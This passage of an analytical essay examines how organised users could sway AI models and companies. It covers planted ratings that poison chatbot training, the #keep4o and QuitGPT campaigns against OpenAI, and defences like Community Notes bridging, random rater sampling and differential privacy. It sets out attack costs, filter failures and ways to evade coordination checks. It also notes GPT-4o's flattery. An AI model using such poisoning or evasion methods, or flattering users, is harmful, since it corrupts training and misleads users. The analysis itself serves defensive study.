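The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. The researchers trained a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an outdated American name. The model then wrote like somebody from the nineteenth century in 8.1 per cent of its answers to prompts with the name Michael. When they added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent.

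This applies only partly to a rating campaign. Clarke and colleagues used example replies, not ratings, and the effect depended on the planted examples having a feature that the clean ones lacked. Clean data on unrelated subjects weakened the effect, and it didn't appear with too few planted examples. But a similar kind of harm occurred in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where a chatbot learned to treat a small set of users differently. If a group wanted to change answers only for people who mention a certain town or illness, that mention would be the distinguishing feature, and honest ratings on similar subjects might then teach the model to distinguish more sharply between those people and everyone else.

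### What filters miss

Hilel and colleagues' prompts are odd enough that a company might spot them. Few honest users ask a chatbot to pick between two statements and then reward the false one, and doing it hundreds of times should stand out even more. The researchers acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings, and say they contacted the major providers before publishing.

Filters do worse when planted data look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three programs designed to flag unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. In most configurations, these filters found none of the planted examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject. Clarke and colleagues' results also suggest that if a company tested a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone, it might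 see no effect and wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

Checking whether each rating is fair would not always help either. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that handle images as well as text. The preferred reply is better and every label is correct, but the attacker manipulates the model by altering the images in ways people can't see. These studies concern example conversations and contributed datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about thumbs-up ratings. Nobody seems to have published a test of filters on the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

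A company may not need ratings when a computer can check the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training with fixed scoring rules leaves an attacker no outside preferences to poison. Such rules could reject code that skips a security check, but they are much less useful for judging whether a reply is kind or describes a dispute fairly.

### From a small model to a commercial chatbot

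No one has publicly shown that planted ratings changed a deployed commercial chatbot. No one appears to have independently repeated Hilel and colleagues' experiments, or run them on a model close in size to the leading ones.

In the poster's one result for a commercial model, GPT-5 responded to the researchers' prompts with the false statement 43 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Zephyr. So the first step, getting the model to write something false that the attacker can reward, works on a far more capable system. The second step is training on the reward, and only OpenAI can do that to the version everyone uses. Souly and colleagues planted examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but that changes only the customer's own copy.

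A real company would also mix users' ratings with other signals, and might give them little direct influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in commercial use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were too easy to exploit as a reward, so the developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Planted ratings could still affect that ranking, but less than in the study, where KTO trained on every click.

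These differences all suggest that planted ratings would succeed less often on a large commercial service than the published rates. But only the companies could measure the true rates, and they have not published any such test.

### Why one person may be enough

A lone attacker, like the operator of many sock puppets, needs nobody else's help and so faces neither Madison's obstacles nor Olson's. Such an attacker also makes fewer of the mistakes that Karan and colleagues found damaging, because nobody else has to follow the instructions. If a few hundred ratings from one account can change a model, the difficulty of concert does not protect against a lone attacker.

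Whether one person can supply enough ratings depends on whether the effect comes from the number of planted ratings or their share of the total. The basic experiment used 200 planted ratings, which would take less than two hours at half a minute each, but they only changed multiple-choice answers. Getting false facts into 16 per cent of open answers took 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, or about a week of full-time work.

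Suppose a company trains on ten million ratings. If the attacker still needs 5,000, the job still takes one person a week. If the number grows with the square root of the total, as in *Tuning without Peeking*, the attacker needs about 158,000 ratings, which would take eight months. If the attacker needs half of all the ratings, the job would take one person 20 years, so a human attacker would need a large organised group and the difficulty of concert would matter again. Hilel and colleagues' data don't show which of these holds for open answers, because the planted ratings in their mixture were both numerous and half of the total.

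An attacker can use software to submit ratings, but a company can limit how many it accepts from one account. With a limit of ten, 5,000 ratings would take 500 accounts. The attacker could recruit 499 other people and face every obstacle Madison described, or open or buy the accounts without telling anyone.

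## Have organised users changed what AI companies do?

Organised users can put public pressure on the people who run an AI company instead of trying to influence a model through its training. Two campaigns did this to OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, one to keep a model the company was withdrawing and the other over its contract with the US military. OpenAI made a concession after each, though a smaller one than the campaigners wanted.

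### GPT-4o disappears and comes back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users got no time to adjust. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and some people on Reddit complained that GPT-5 was worse at the emotional nuance and roleplay they relied on.

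The next day Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He promised to bring the model back for subscribers and said OpenAI would decide how long to support it based on how much they used it. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The protest needed little organising to get this far. The protesters had all lost GPT-4o at about the same time, knew who was responsible and wanted the same thing. OpenAI had in effect set the issue and the date, which solved much of Madison's problem of acting in unison. The hashtag #keep4o then helped the protesters find each other.

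### What drove the protesters

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published under the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Some did both. One person called the model a partner in a creative business, while another wrote, "I lost my digital friend".

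Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned these private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of those that said little or nothing about lost choice. Lai calls this result suggestive. Only 31 posts used coercive terms, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28 per cent of all the posts, so a few people could be responsible for much of the difference. Another 41 posts mentioned the loss of choice more mildly, and they were no more likely to talk about rights than those that said little or nothing about it.

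Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were all already protesting, so the study can't show why they joined when other users didn't. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) nevertheless cites it as proof that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance.

The study also can't show how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time agreed with the protesters. Its 381 accounts had chosen to post under a slogan that people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to use. It also left out other languages and platforms, and everyone who was unhappy but said nothing. A random sample of 381 ChatGPT users would have measured support to within about five percentage points.

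A larger collection of posts has the same problem. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) gathered 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them by theme. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 11 per cent were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions, and only 2 per cent were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. The posts had attracted 58 million views by the time Wu collected them, an average of more than 9,000 per account. A few thousand committed people can therefore look like a much larger movement to anyone who follows the hashtag.

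Both studies use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation that disappoints you) and voice (staying and complaining). Lai suggests that many protesters chose voice because they thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. People who believe this gain nothing by moving to another chatbot. In Olson's terms, they value success unusually highly, so they have more reason than most users to spend hours on a campaign.

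### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could mean 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The estimate may be too low, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users.

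The campaigners objected that OpenAI had counted free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. The objection is fair if the figure covers all users, as OpenAI's wording suggests. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. The campaigners also blamed the system OpenAI had introduced in September, which could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model whatever the user had selected. That could have discouraged people from choosing GPT-4o. Even so, a corrected figure would probably show that most paying users had moved to other models.

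The campaign's petition had over 13,000 signatures by 2 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and almost 21,000 just after the retirement, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*. That is about one signature for every 43,000 weekly users of ChatGPT, but one for every five daily users of GPT-4o, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. The petition therefore represented a tiny part of the public but perhaps a substantial part of the people who would be affected by losing GPT-4o.

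Supporters also sent thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest. In a press release of 10 February, they demanded that OpenAI keep the model available, publish its weights so that others could run it, and issue a signed apology. They threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" if OpenAI refused. OpenAI retired the model on schedule but let business and education customers keep it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

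The August protest gained GPT-4o's users about six months. Restoring the model was an easy concession when OpenAI had just surprised its customers and had little idea how many would switch. By February it had the usage figures that Altman had said would decide the matter, and the campaigners were asking it to maintain an old model indefinitely, which would have been more expensive.

The campaigners may have had a more lasting effect on other models. OpenAI said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company had a reason to say this while retiring GPT-4o, and it didn't explain how much of the feedback came from the campaign. The campaigners thought GPT-5.1 was colder. Still, OpenAI's claim is plausible, and it would mean that a small group had influenced models used by far more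 people. Making warmth a setting limits that influence, because people who dislike it can turn it down.

OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 too, on 11 March. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff told protesters in *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on the company's forum, that such decisions "can’t be reversed from a forum thread", but also asked them for examples comparing GPT-5.1's answers with GPT-5.2's. Complaints can evidently help developers design the next model even when they fail to save the old one.

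### Did the campaigners coordinate their ratings?

There appears to be no published evidence that #keep4o's supporters coordinated their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The press release calls for cancellations and appeals to regulators and investors, but doesn't mention ratings. Neither Lai nor Wu reports such a plan. Supporters could still have made one in a private chat or an obscure Reddit thread, and OpenAI has not published the records that would show it.

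The nearest examples fall short of organised users capturing the feedback that trains a model. On the OpenAI forum, one user who wanted to keep GPT-5.1 reported being invited to review a conversation after giving a thumbs-down, and encouraged others to look for an invitation "so we can all together make the models better". These users were sharing real complaints, not planning to give false ratings. The Decoder reports that some of OpenAI's replies on Reddit may have disappeared from view because so many users downvoted them. Those votes didn't train ChatGPT, and angry readers could have cast them without coordinating.

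Ratings were also a poor way to save GPT-4o. They can affect how a company trains its next model, but managers decide when to withdraw an old one. People who wanted GPT-5.2 to resemble GPT-4o had a better reason to rate GPT-5.2's answers strategically. They might have done so without thinking of it as strategy, by giving a thumbs-down to every reply that seemed cold.

### One-star reviews after the Pentagon deal

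The second dispute began when OpenAI's rival Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (the Trump administration's "Department of War") use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department the same day.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for the reaction from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775 per cent on the Saturday, doubled on the Sunday and passed 5,000 on the Monday, an increase of 480 per cent in a day. US uninstalls rose 295 per cent on the Saturday.

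The percentages make the first day of the protest sound bigger than it was. If all the review figures cover the same store, Monday's 5,000 one-star reviews imply about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and only 50 on Friday. Saturday's 775 per cent rise was therefore fewer than 400 extra reviews. By Monday the protest was much larger, but still very small compared with ChatGPT's audience.

ChatGPT use also changed less sharply than uninstalls did. Its daily US users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but Lee reports that they were down only 2 per cent from the previous week, so some of the weekend's fall was probably routine. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 per cent on the Monday. However, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT that day for the first time, which would have worried OpenAI even if few of its own users had left.

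### How much of this was organised?

The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that already existed, had started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund MAGA Inc, a political group supporting Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, they say their first Instagram post got 20 million views. They credit the historian Rutger Bregman with the idea that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. Switching chatbots fits that description because several companies offer a similar product and a user can leave in minutes, though GPT-4o's admirers had no such substitute for that model.

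Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants by 2 March. It later claimed 4.5 million. These totals don't measure cancellations. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, an intermediate figure of 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. The organisers estimate that they directly caused 200,000 cancellations, which would be about 4 per cent of the 4.5 million. Psst.org did not verify this estimate. The organisers also say uninstalls rose almost 600 per cent, twice Sensor Tower's figure, so their other numbers deserve caution.

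It is even less clear that anyone organised the reviews. Futurism reports that QuitGPT's website asked supporters to leave ChatGPT, cancel paid subscriptions or spread the word on social media, but that list did not include reviewing the app. People may have called for reviews elsewhere, but news of the deal had also reached millions of readers at once. Some would have thought of leaving a one-star review on their own, and others could have copied them.

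A rise from 50 reviews to 5,000 over three days could come from organisers recruiting more people, from growing press coverage, or from both, and the timing doesn't show which. Cantone and colleagues faced the same problem with reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*. The boycott was at least partly organised, but the reviews may have been mostly a shared reaction.

### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, Altman admitted that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. The same day, OpenAI added an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new terms barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said that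 the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

OpenAI had already listed mass domestic surveillance among the uses it would not allow, so the update tightened an existing promise and left the contract in place. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed the changes but not formally signed them. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled statements raised further questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new terms also leave room for argument about surveillance that is a by-product of something else.

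Axios attributes the changes to a widespread backlash over surveillance, so public pressure almost certainly mattered. It is much harder to judge how much the reviews contributed. The estimates above suggest that only about 1,300 people had left one-star reviews over the weekend, and OpenAI was also facing hostile coverage, rising downloads of a rival app and, according to QuitGPT's organisers, pressure from employees. It would probably have revised the contract even if nobody had reviewed the app.

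### Protest or faction?

Madison judged factions by their aims, and by that test asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in a menu for paying customers was hardly factional. Other users could ignore the model, and the main cost fell on the company, which could refuse. The demand to publish the weights is harder to classify. Publishing them would have preserved the model for its admirers but also let anyone run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

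GPT-4o's possible harms complicate even the milder demand. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it was too flattering, and the company later said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, GPT-4o's design may have helped create the movement to defend it.

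That is a reason to examine the campaigners' claims carefully, but not to dismiss them. Their press release describes GPT-4o as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people and cites a survey of 604 users. Because the campaign ran the survey itself, the results can't show how common these benefits were. Some of the people described in the press release may still have lost something valuable. Users whose attachment began with flattery can also have a fair complaint, such as that two weeks is not "plenty of notice".

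The boycott raises Dahl's difficulty more sharply. Its organisers believe they are defending citizens against surveillance and authoritarian government, which would make them the opposite of a faction. A supporter of the contract could answer that an elected government needs good technology to defend the country, and that a partisan minority is trying to deny it that technology by hurting a supplier. QuitGPT's demand that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump makes the charge of partisanship easy to understand. Each side can call the other a faction under Madison's definition, because they disagree about what the common good requires.

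The case for letting users organise is strong, whatever one thinks of these particular aims. Users don't elect OpenAI's managers, and one person who cancels a subscription will not change a company's policy. Madison warned in *Consolidation* of the silence that follows when people cannot combine. GPT-4o's users had no say in its removal, but they got it back a day later because they complained together. Their joint complaint was close to what Madison called a "defensive concert".

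Managers may mistake the users who complain for their users as a whole. A hashtag attracts supporters and gives everyone else little way to take part. Reporters can present a few hundred reviews as a striking percentage, and organisers can count people who only shared a post along with those who stopped using the product. Even without fake accounts or lies, this can produce the counterfeit opinion that Madison feared.

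Companies can check better than most because they know what their customers use. But OpenAI chose which figure to publish about GPT-4o, and its figure of 0.1 per cent apparently didn't separate people who had rejected the model from people who couldn't select it. Usage also doesn't show how much a choice matters to users. A random survey of paying users could have measured how many wanted to keep GPT-4o and how badly they would miss it, but neither the campaign nor OpenAI published one.

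Open campaigns at least give others a chance to make these objections. OpenAI knew what #keep4o wanted, could compare its size with the total number of users, and could refuse. If the same 20,000 people had quietly given a thumbs-up to every affectionate answer, the company might have seen only that some users liked affection, and trained its next model accordingly. But openness doesn't make a group's aim fair. Madison's debtors would still have been a faction if they had signed a public petition to cancel everyone's debts.

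## What makes coordination difficult again, and at what cost?

A quiet ratings campaign is harder to see than a public protest, so a company that learns from ratings has more reason to make organising difficult. It can make accounts expensive, look for accounts that vote together, require support from people who usually disagree, or choose the raters itself. All of these methods also hinder some honest users.

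Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers add short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's work. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can test attacks on it far more thoroughly than attacks on the user feedback that any AI company collects.

### Making accounts expensive

An operator with enough accounts doesn't need to coordinate with anyone else. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported in August 2026 that X had found 200,000 bot-farm accounts, about 200 of which posted against AI data centres.

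To rate notes on X, people need an account at least six months old and a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, estimates that a number costs about 3 dollars a month. At that price, numbers for 200,000 accounts would cost 600,000 dollars a month, but numbers for the 500 accounts in the earlier example of planted ratings would cost only 1,500 dollars a month.

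Phone checks do even less to stop 500 volunteers, who already have phones. Chatbot Arena's logins and Steam's purchase requirement have the same weakness. Phone checks also exclude people who can't or won't give a number, and Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that stricter checks would keep out more legitimate contributors. The loss of privacy would be greater for a chatbot than for Community Notes, because rating a response often sends the company the whole conversation, and a phone number would tie that conversation to a person.

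### Looking for accounts that vote together

Accounts that act together leave a pattern in their ratings. X looks for accounts whose ratings coincide unusually often, and may drop those ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that then scores too low must collect more ratings before it can appear. Selvam and colleagues expect these checks to become more effective as a group reuses its accounts on more notes. A group that uses each account only once leaves much less of a pattern.

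Unlike a phone check, this method can catch volunteers as well as sock puppets, because it depends on how accounts behave and not on who owns them. But people who honestly agree also vote alike. If GPT-4o's admirers had all given a thumbs-down to every cold answer from its successor, their accounts might have looked like one operator's, even if nobody had organised them. A company that discarded their ratings would have ignored the views of a real group of customers.

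The method also needs a record of who rated what, preferably over months. A company may lack this record if it removes users' identities from their ratings, as Anthropic does. In simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, similar checks on votes about AI models missed most attackers who also cast enough normal votes.

### Requiring opponents to agree

At first, Community Notes showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi (2026) recounts that contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side, so the system adopted bridging, which counts support only when it comes from people who usually disagree. X now says a note appears if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful.

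To apply this rule, X's software treats each rating as a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then predicts the ratings with a formula:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software chooses the numbers on the right to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. No one labels raters as left-wing or right-wing. A rater's viewpoint is the number that best explains which notes that person likes, and in practice it usually matches their politics. A note normally needs a quality score of at least 0.40 to appear.

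Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, and the average and leniency together come to 0.3. Everyone on the right rates a note as helpful, and everyone on the left rates it as not helpful. If *q* is the note's quality and *v* its viewpoint, then

right: 0.3 + *q* + *v* = 1

left: 0.3 + *q* − *v* = 0

The solution is *q* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, so the note doesn't appear. If another thousand people on the right rate it as helpful, the equations don't change, so its quality score stays the same. The note's viewpoint already explains why the right likes it. If the left also found the note helpful, its quality score would be 0.7.

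A one-sided group can't get round this by picking a note that its opponents have ignored. With no ratings from the left, only the first equation remains, and many pairs of numbers satisfy it. The software chooses among them by penalising large numbers, and Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty is five times heavier for quality than for viewpoint. The software therefore attributes most of the support to viewpoint and estimates the note's quality at about 0.12.

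(The real scores move slightly as votes arrive, because the penalty matters more when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero.)

With bridging, a thousand people who already agree can't publish a note by themselves. They have to win over some of their opponents, who may refuse or expose the plan. Even a group that feels no shame about its aims therefore faces again the distrust that Madison thought would hinder a large conspiracy.

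### Silencing a note

Stopping opponents from agreeing is easier than making them agree. In March 2025, a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note that corrected one of its posts on X. According to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), the note had appeared about three hours after the post, but lost its helpful status within about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, since published notes attract more ratings anyway and only approved contributors can vote.

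Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated larger campaigns by running X's published algorithm on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. Some raters coordinated by voting against every helpful note with one political leaning and rating everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 20 per cent of the total, the algorithm suppressed all the helpful notes they targeted and treated other notes much as before.

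Twenty per cent of the people who had rated notes on X by June 2025 is about 230,000 people, and the difficulty of concert is again a serious obstacle for a campaign of that size. But the share needed fell to as little as 5 per cent in some simulations where honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to political leaning.

Raters who didn't coordinate did more damage, probably because they misrated notes of both leanings. If about 12 per cent of raters independently voted against any note they found helpful, all the published notes were unhelpful. X's algorithm discards raters whose ratings differ too often from its final decisions, which worked well while there were few bad raters. Once there were enough of them to change those decisions, the algorithm no longer identified them as unreliable.

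Suppressing a single note takes far fewer people. Laprevotte simulated attacks on X's main formula by accounts with an established rating history. One account was enough to remove a targeted note for 24 per cent of published notes, and twenty were enough for 93 per cent. Getting a pending note over the threshold was much harder with only a few accounts. Five could do it for only 4 per cent of pending notes, though twenty could do it for 67 per cent. The simulation used an imperfect copy of the formula and left out several of X's other checks, so these figures overstate what an attacker could do on X itself.

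A defence against suppression can make promotion easier. Laprevotte proposes also publishing a note if its support from both sides is at least as strong as that for five notes X has already published, and the opposition to it is no stronger. The note must still pass this test with an extra hostile vote. With this rule added, one account could suppress only 5.6 per cent of its targets, but five accounts could promote 17.7 per cent of theirs.

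Bridging can keep helpful notes from being published even when nobody attacks it. In most of Truong and colleagues' simulations with only honest raters, the algorithm failed to publish over 40 per cent of the helpful notes. The main problem seems to be a shortage of ratings, since each rater judged fewer than 1 per cent of the notes. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones.

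On X, about 9 per cent of Community Notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who will ever see the post have seen it. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the firm NewsGuard checked false claims about the US midterms and found no visible note on 93.1 per cent of them. Disagreement between raters may explain only part of this, because some posts may never have attracted a good note.

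### Accounts that pose as opponents

Bridging also depends on identifying who disagrees with whom, and the software infers this only from past ratings. If an account has voted like a left-wing rater, the software treats it as one, even if it belongs to a right-wing campaign.

In the earlier example, another thousand votes from the right made no difference. Suppose 20 people on the left rate the note as not helpful. If 14 accounts that only appear left-wing rate it as helpful, the left's average rating rises from 0 to 0.41. If we ignore the penalty on large numbers, the note's quality rises to just over 0.40, and the note appears. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

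The researchers tested the idea in simulations on X's published data and did not manipulate any live notes. They first checked whether a set of accounts could acquire a range of false viewpoints by rating existing notes. A hundred simulated accounts, each rating a hundred notes, covered most of the range of real users' viewpoints. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings from such accounts would push a real note over the threshold.

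Fewer than ten extra ratings would have been enough to promote up to 10.7 per cent of the notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median. That figure assumes the accounts could take any viewpoint in the full range, and it falls to 7 per cent with the narrower range the simulated accounts actually reached. Notes just short of the threshold were much easier to promote, while none of those that X's formula had clearly rejected could be promoted with so few ratings. Bridging therefore protected well against the worst notes but much less well against mediocre ones.

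The formula can also raise a note's quality score when someone votes against it. This can happen if the note's supporters all hold similar views and the opposing voter is more extreme on their own side. The formula treats the vote as evidence that support grows towards the centre, so it scores the note as having broader appeal, even though only people with similar views have supported it.

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of promoting one vulnerable note at $30.50: $30 for ten phone numbers and 50 cents for voting time. This estimate leaves out the work of building up each account's history and covers only the main formula. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but accounts that already pose as both sides can easily meet that rule. The checks for accounts that vote together are a bigger obstacle to anyone who wants to do this repeatedly. A promoted note also becomes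 visible to honest raters, who may vote it back down.

Bridging thus works much better against an honest faction than against a deceptive one. Partisans who rate according to their views identify themselves as one side, and the formula discounts their votes. A single operator can create accounts on both sides. Real volunteers could also pose as both sides, but each would have to follow the plan accurately and spend weeks voting for things they dislike. That takes far more concert than a request to downvote one note.

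X's openness makes the deception easier, because anyone can download the ratings and work out where accounts stand. X could keep the data secret, but then outsiders couldn't find weaknesses like these. AI companies publish neither their users' ratings nor the rules for weighing them, which gives attackers less information but leaves users unable to check whether a company ignores their ratings.

### Would bridging work on a chatbot?

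The nearest trial so far is on X, which, as Laprevotte recounts, has let outside developers' AI systems write notes since July 2025. Human contributors rate these notes in the same way as notes by people. The trial shows that bridging can select among AI-written notes, but selecting which notes appear is different from training a model on the ratings.

Community Notes relies on many people rating the same note, whereas usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer. To use the same method, a company would have to group similar answers or show one answer to many users. It would also need enough ratings from each user to estimate their viewpoint. Most users rate too few answers for that, so the company would have to ignore their ratings or guess their viewpoints.

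Even with enough data, bridging would not correct a bias that both sides share. If people on the left and right all enjoy flattery, flattering answers will score highly for quality. Bridging would also do little against a campaign to make a chatbot recommend an obscure brand of headphones, because such a campaign can recruit people from both sides. Adding more kinds of viewpoint to the formula might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software could then treat differences in taste, such as a liking for humour, as important social divisions.

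Bridging is more promising for answers on divisive political subjects, although it could also discount fair complaints. Suppose conservatives correctly object that a chatbot misstates their beliefs, while progressives like its answers. The formula would treat the objection as one side's opinion and give it little weight. This is reasonable if a company wants answers that both sides accept, but agreement across a political divide doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

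### Choosing the raters at random

A group can concentrate its votes because its members choose what to rate. Selvam and colleagues therefore developed a further defence, which X has adopted as population sample filtering. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note, though others can still rate it. It then calculates the note's quality score twice, once from all the ratings and once from only those it requested. If the two scores differ by too much, the note can't appear.

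A campaign can still flood the general ratings, but it can't choose who is in the sample. If X asks 1 per cent of contributors, an operator needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, and the estimated cost of promoting a note rises from about 30 dollars to 3,000. These figures are calculated, and don't measure how much manipulation fell after X introduced the filter. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI and so have an interest in its success, though they also published its weaknesses.

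The filter only blocks notes, so it protects against false promotion but can't restore a note that a campaign has voted down. Shadow of Ezra organised this second kind of attack, which Laprevotte's simulations suggest is easier than false promotion. X could also use the sample to rescue notes, but that would give the few people in it more power.

Random ratings are also useful for checking the system. People normally rate a note after seeing the post in their feed, so they often already have views on the subject. Laprevotte used the random ratings as a less biased measure of quality. Random raters found notes helpful 92 per cent of the time when both X and the new rule would publish them, compared with about 86 per cent when only one would. But random ratings are scarce. In one comparison, only 635 of 11,498 notes had enough to give a result.

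The method could make a large difference to AI feedback if the people chosen respond. In the earlier illustration, 20,000 organisers among a million users cut style A's share from 68.6 to 23 per cent. If the company instead asks 10,000 users at random, about 200 will be organisers. If everybody responds, style A gets its true share of 68.6 per cent. If all the organisers respond but only a tenth of the others do, its share is still 58 per cent. But if all the organisers respond and only one in a hundred of the others does, as when rating was voluntary, its share falls back to 23 per cent.

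OpenAI already does something similar when it asks some ChatGPT users to choose between two answers. The company decides when to ask, but users choose the subject of the conversation. Members of a campaign could therefore keep asking about their subject until ChatGPT offers them the choice, although that takes far more effort than a click. To copy X's method fully, OpenAI would have to show one user's conversation to other users, who might learn about somebody's illness or divorce. Its paid contractors already read some real conversations, but random users would be harder to vet and to hold to secrecy.

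Random selection limits the influence of both volunteers and sock puppets, because each group can supply only its share of the sample. It doesn't stop an operator who controls a large part of all accounts, so it works best when accounts are also expensive. Honest campaigners lose some influence over the training, since they too can no longer choose to have their feedback included. But random selection doesn't discard their feedback because they agree with each other, and if many users share their complaint, the sample should show it.

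### Limiting what one person's data can teach

Differential privacy approaches the problem from inside the training. It is a mathematical guarantee that no single record in the data can change the result very much, which makes it hard to work out from the finished model whether somebody's data went into it. The guarantee has a strength, ε, and smaller values mean more privacy. Leaving aside a tiny allowance for failure, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most

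e^ε

If ε is 1, one record can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely. For a group of *k* people, the limit is e^(*k*ε), so ten people acting together could make the result up to 22,000 times as likely, which is almost no protection. One operator with ten accounts counts as ten people. If the company treats each rating as a separate record, one account with ten ratings also counts as a group of ten.

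In practice, the usual method still hinders groups more than this guarantee implies. At each step of training, the company limits how far any one example can move the model's weights, then adds random noise. The limit weakens the influence of a collective's examples, and the noise partly hides the pattern they share.

In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on classifiers for résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank customers. They trained each classifier both without privacy protection and with values of ε from 1 to 15, and varied the size of a simulated collective. In all four cases, stronger privacy protection increased the share of the data that the collective needed in order to succeed almost every time.

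But large collectives still had a strong influence, and the settings that hindered them most also made the classifiers less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't rely on privacy to stop a large group without making its product uncompetitive. They cite earlier research showing that the loss of accuracy can be worse for minorities, who have fewer examples in the data.

The noise added to protect privacy hinders an honest campaign as much as a malicious one. Gig workers seeking fairer treatment from an algorithm, for example, would need more members to have any effect. Solanki and colleagues worry that a company might use privacy as a pretext for weakening them, though they found no specific evidence that any has done so.

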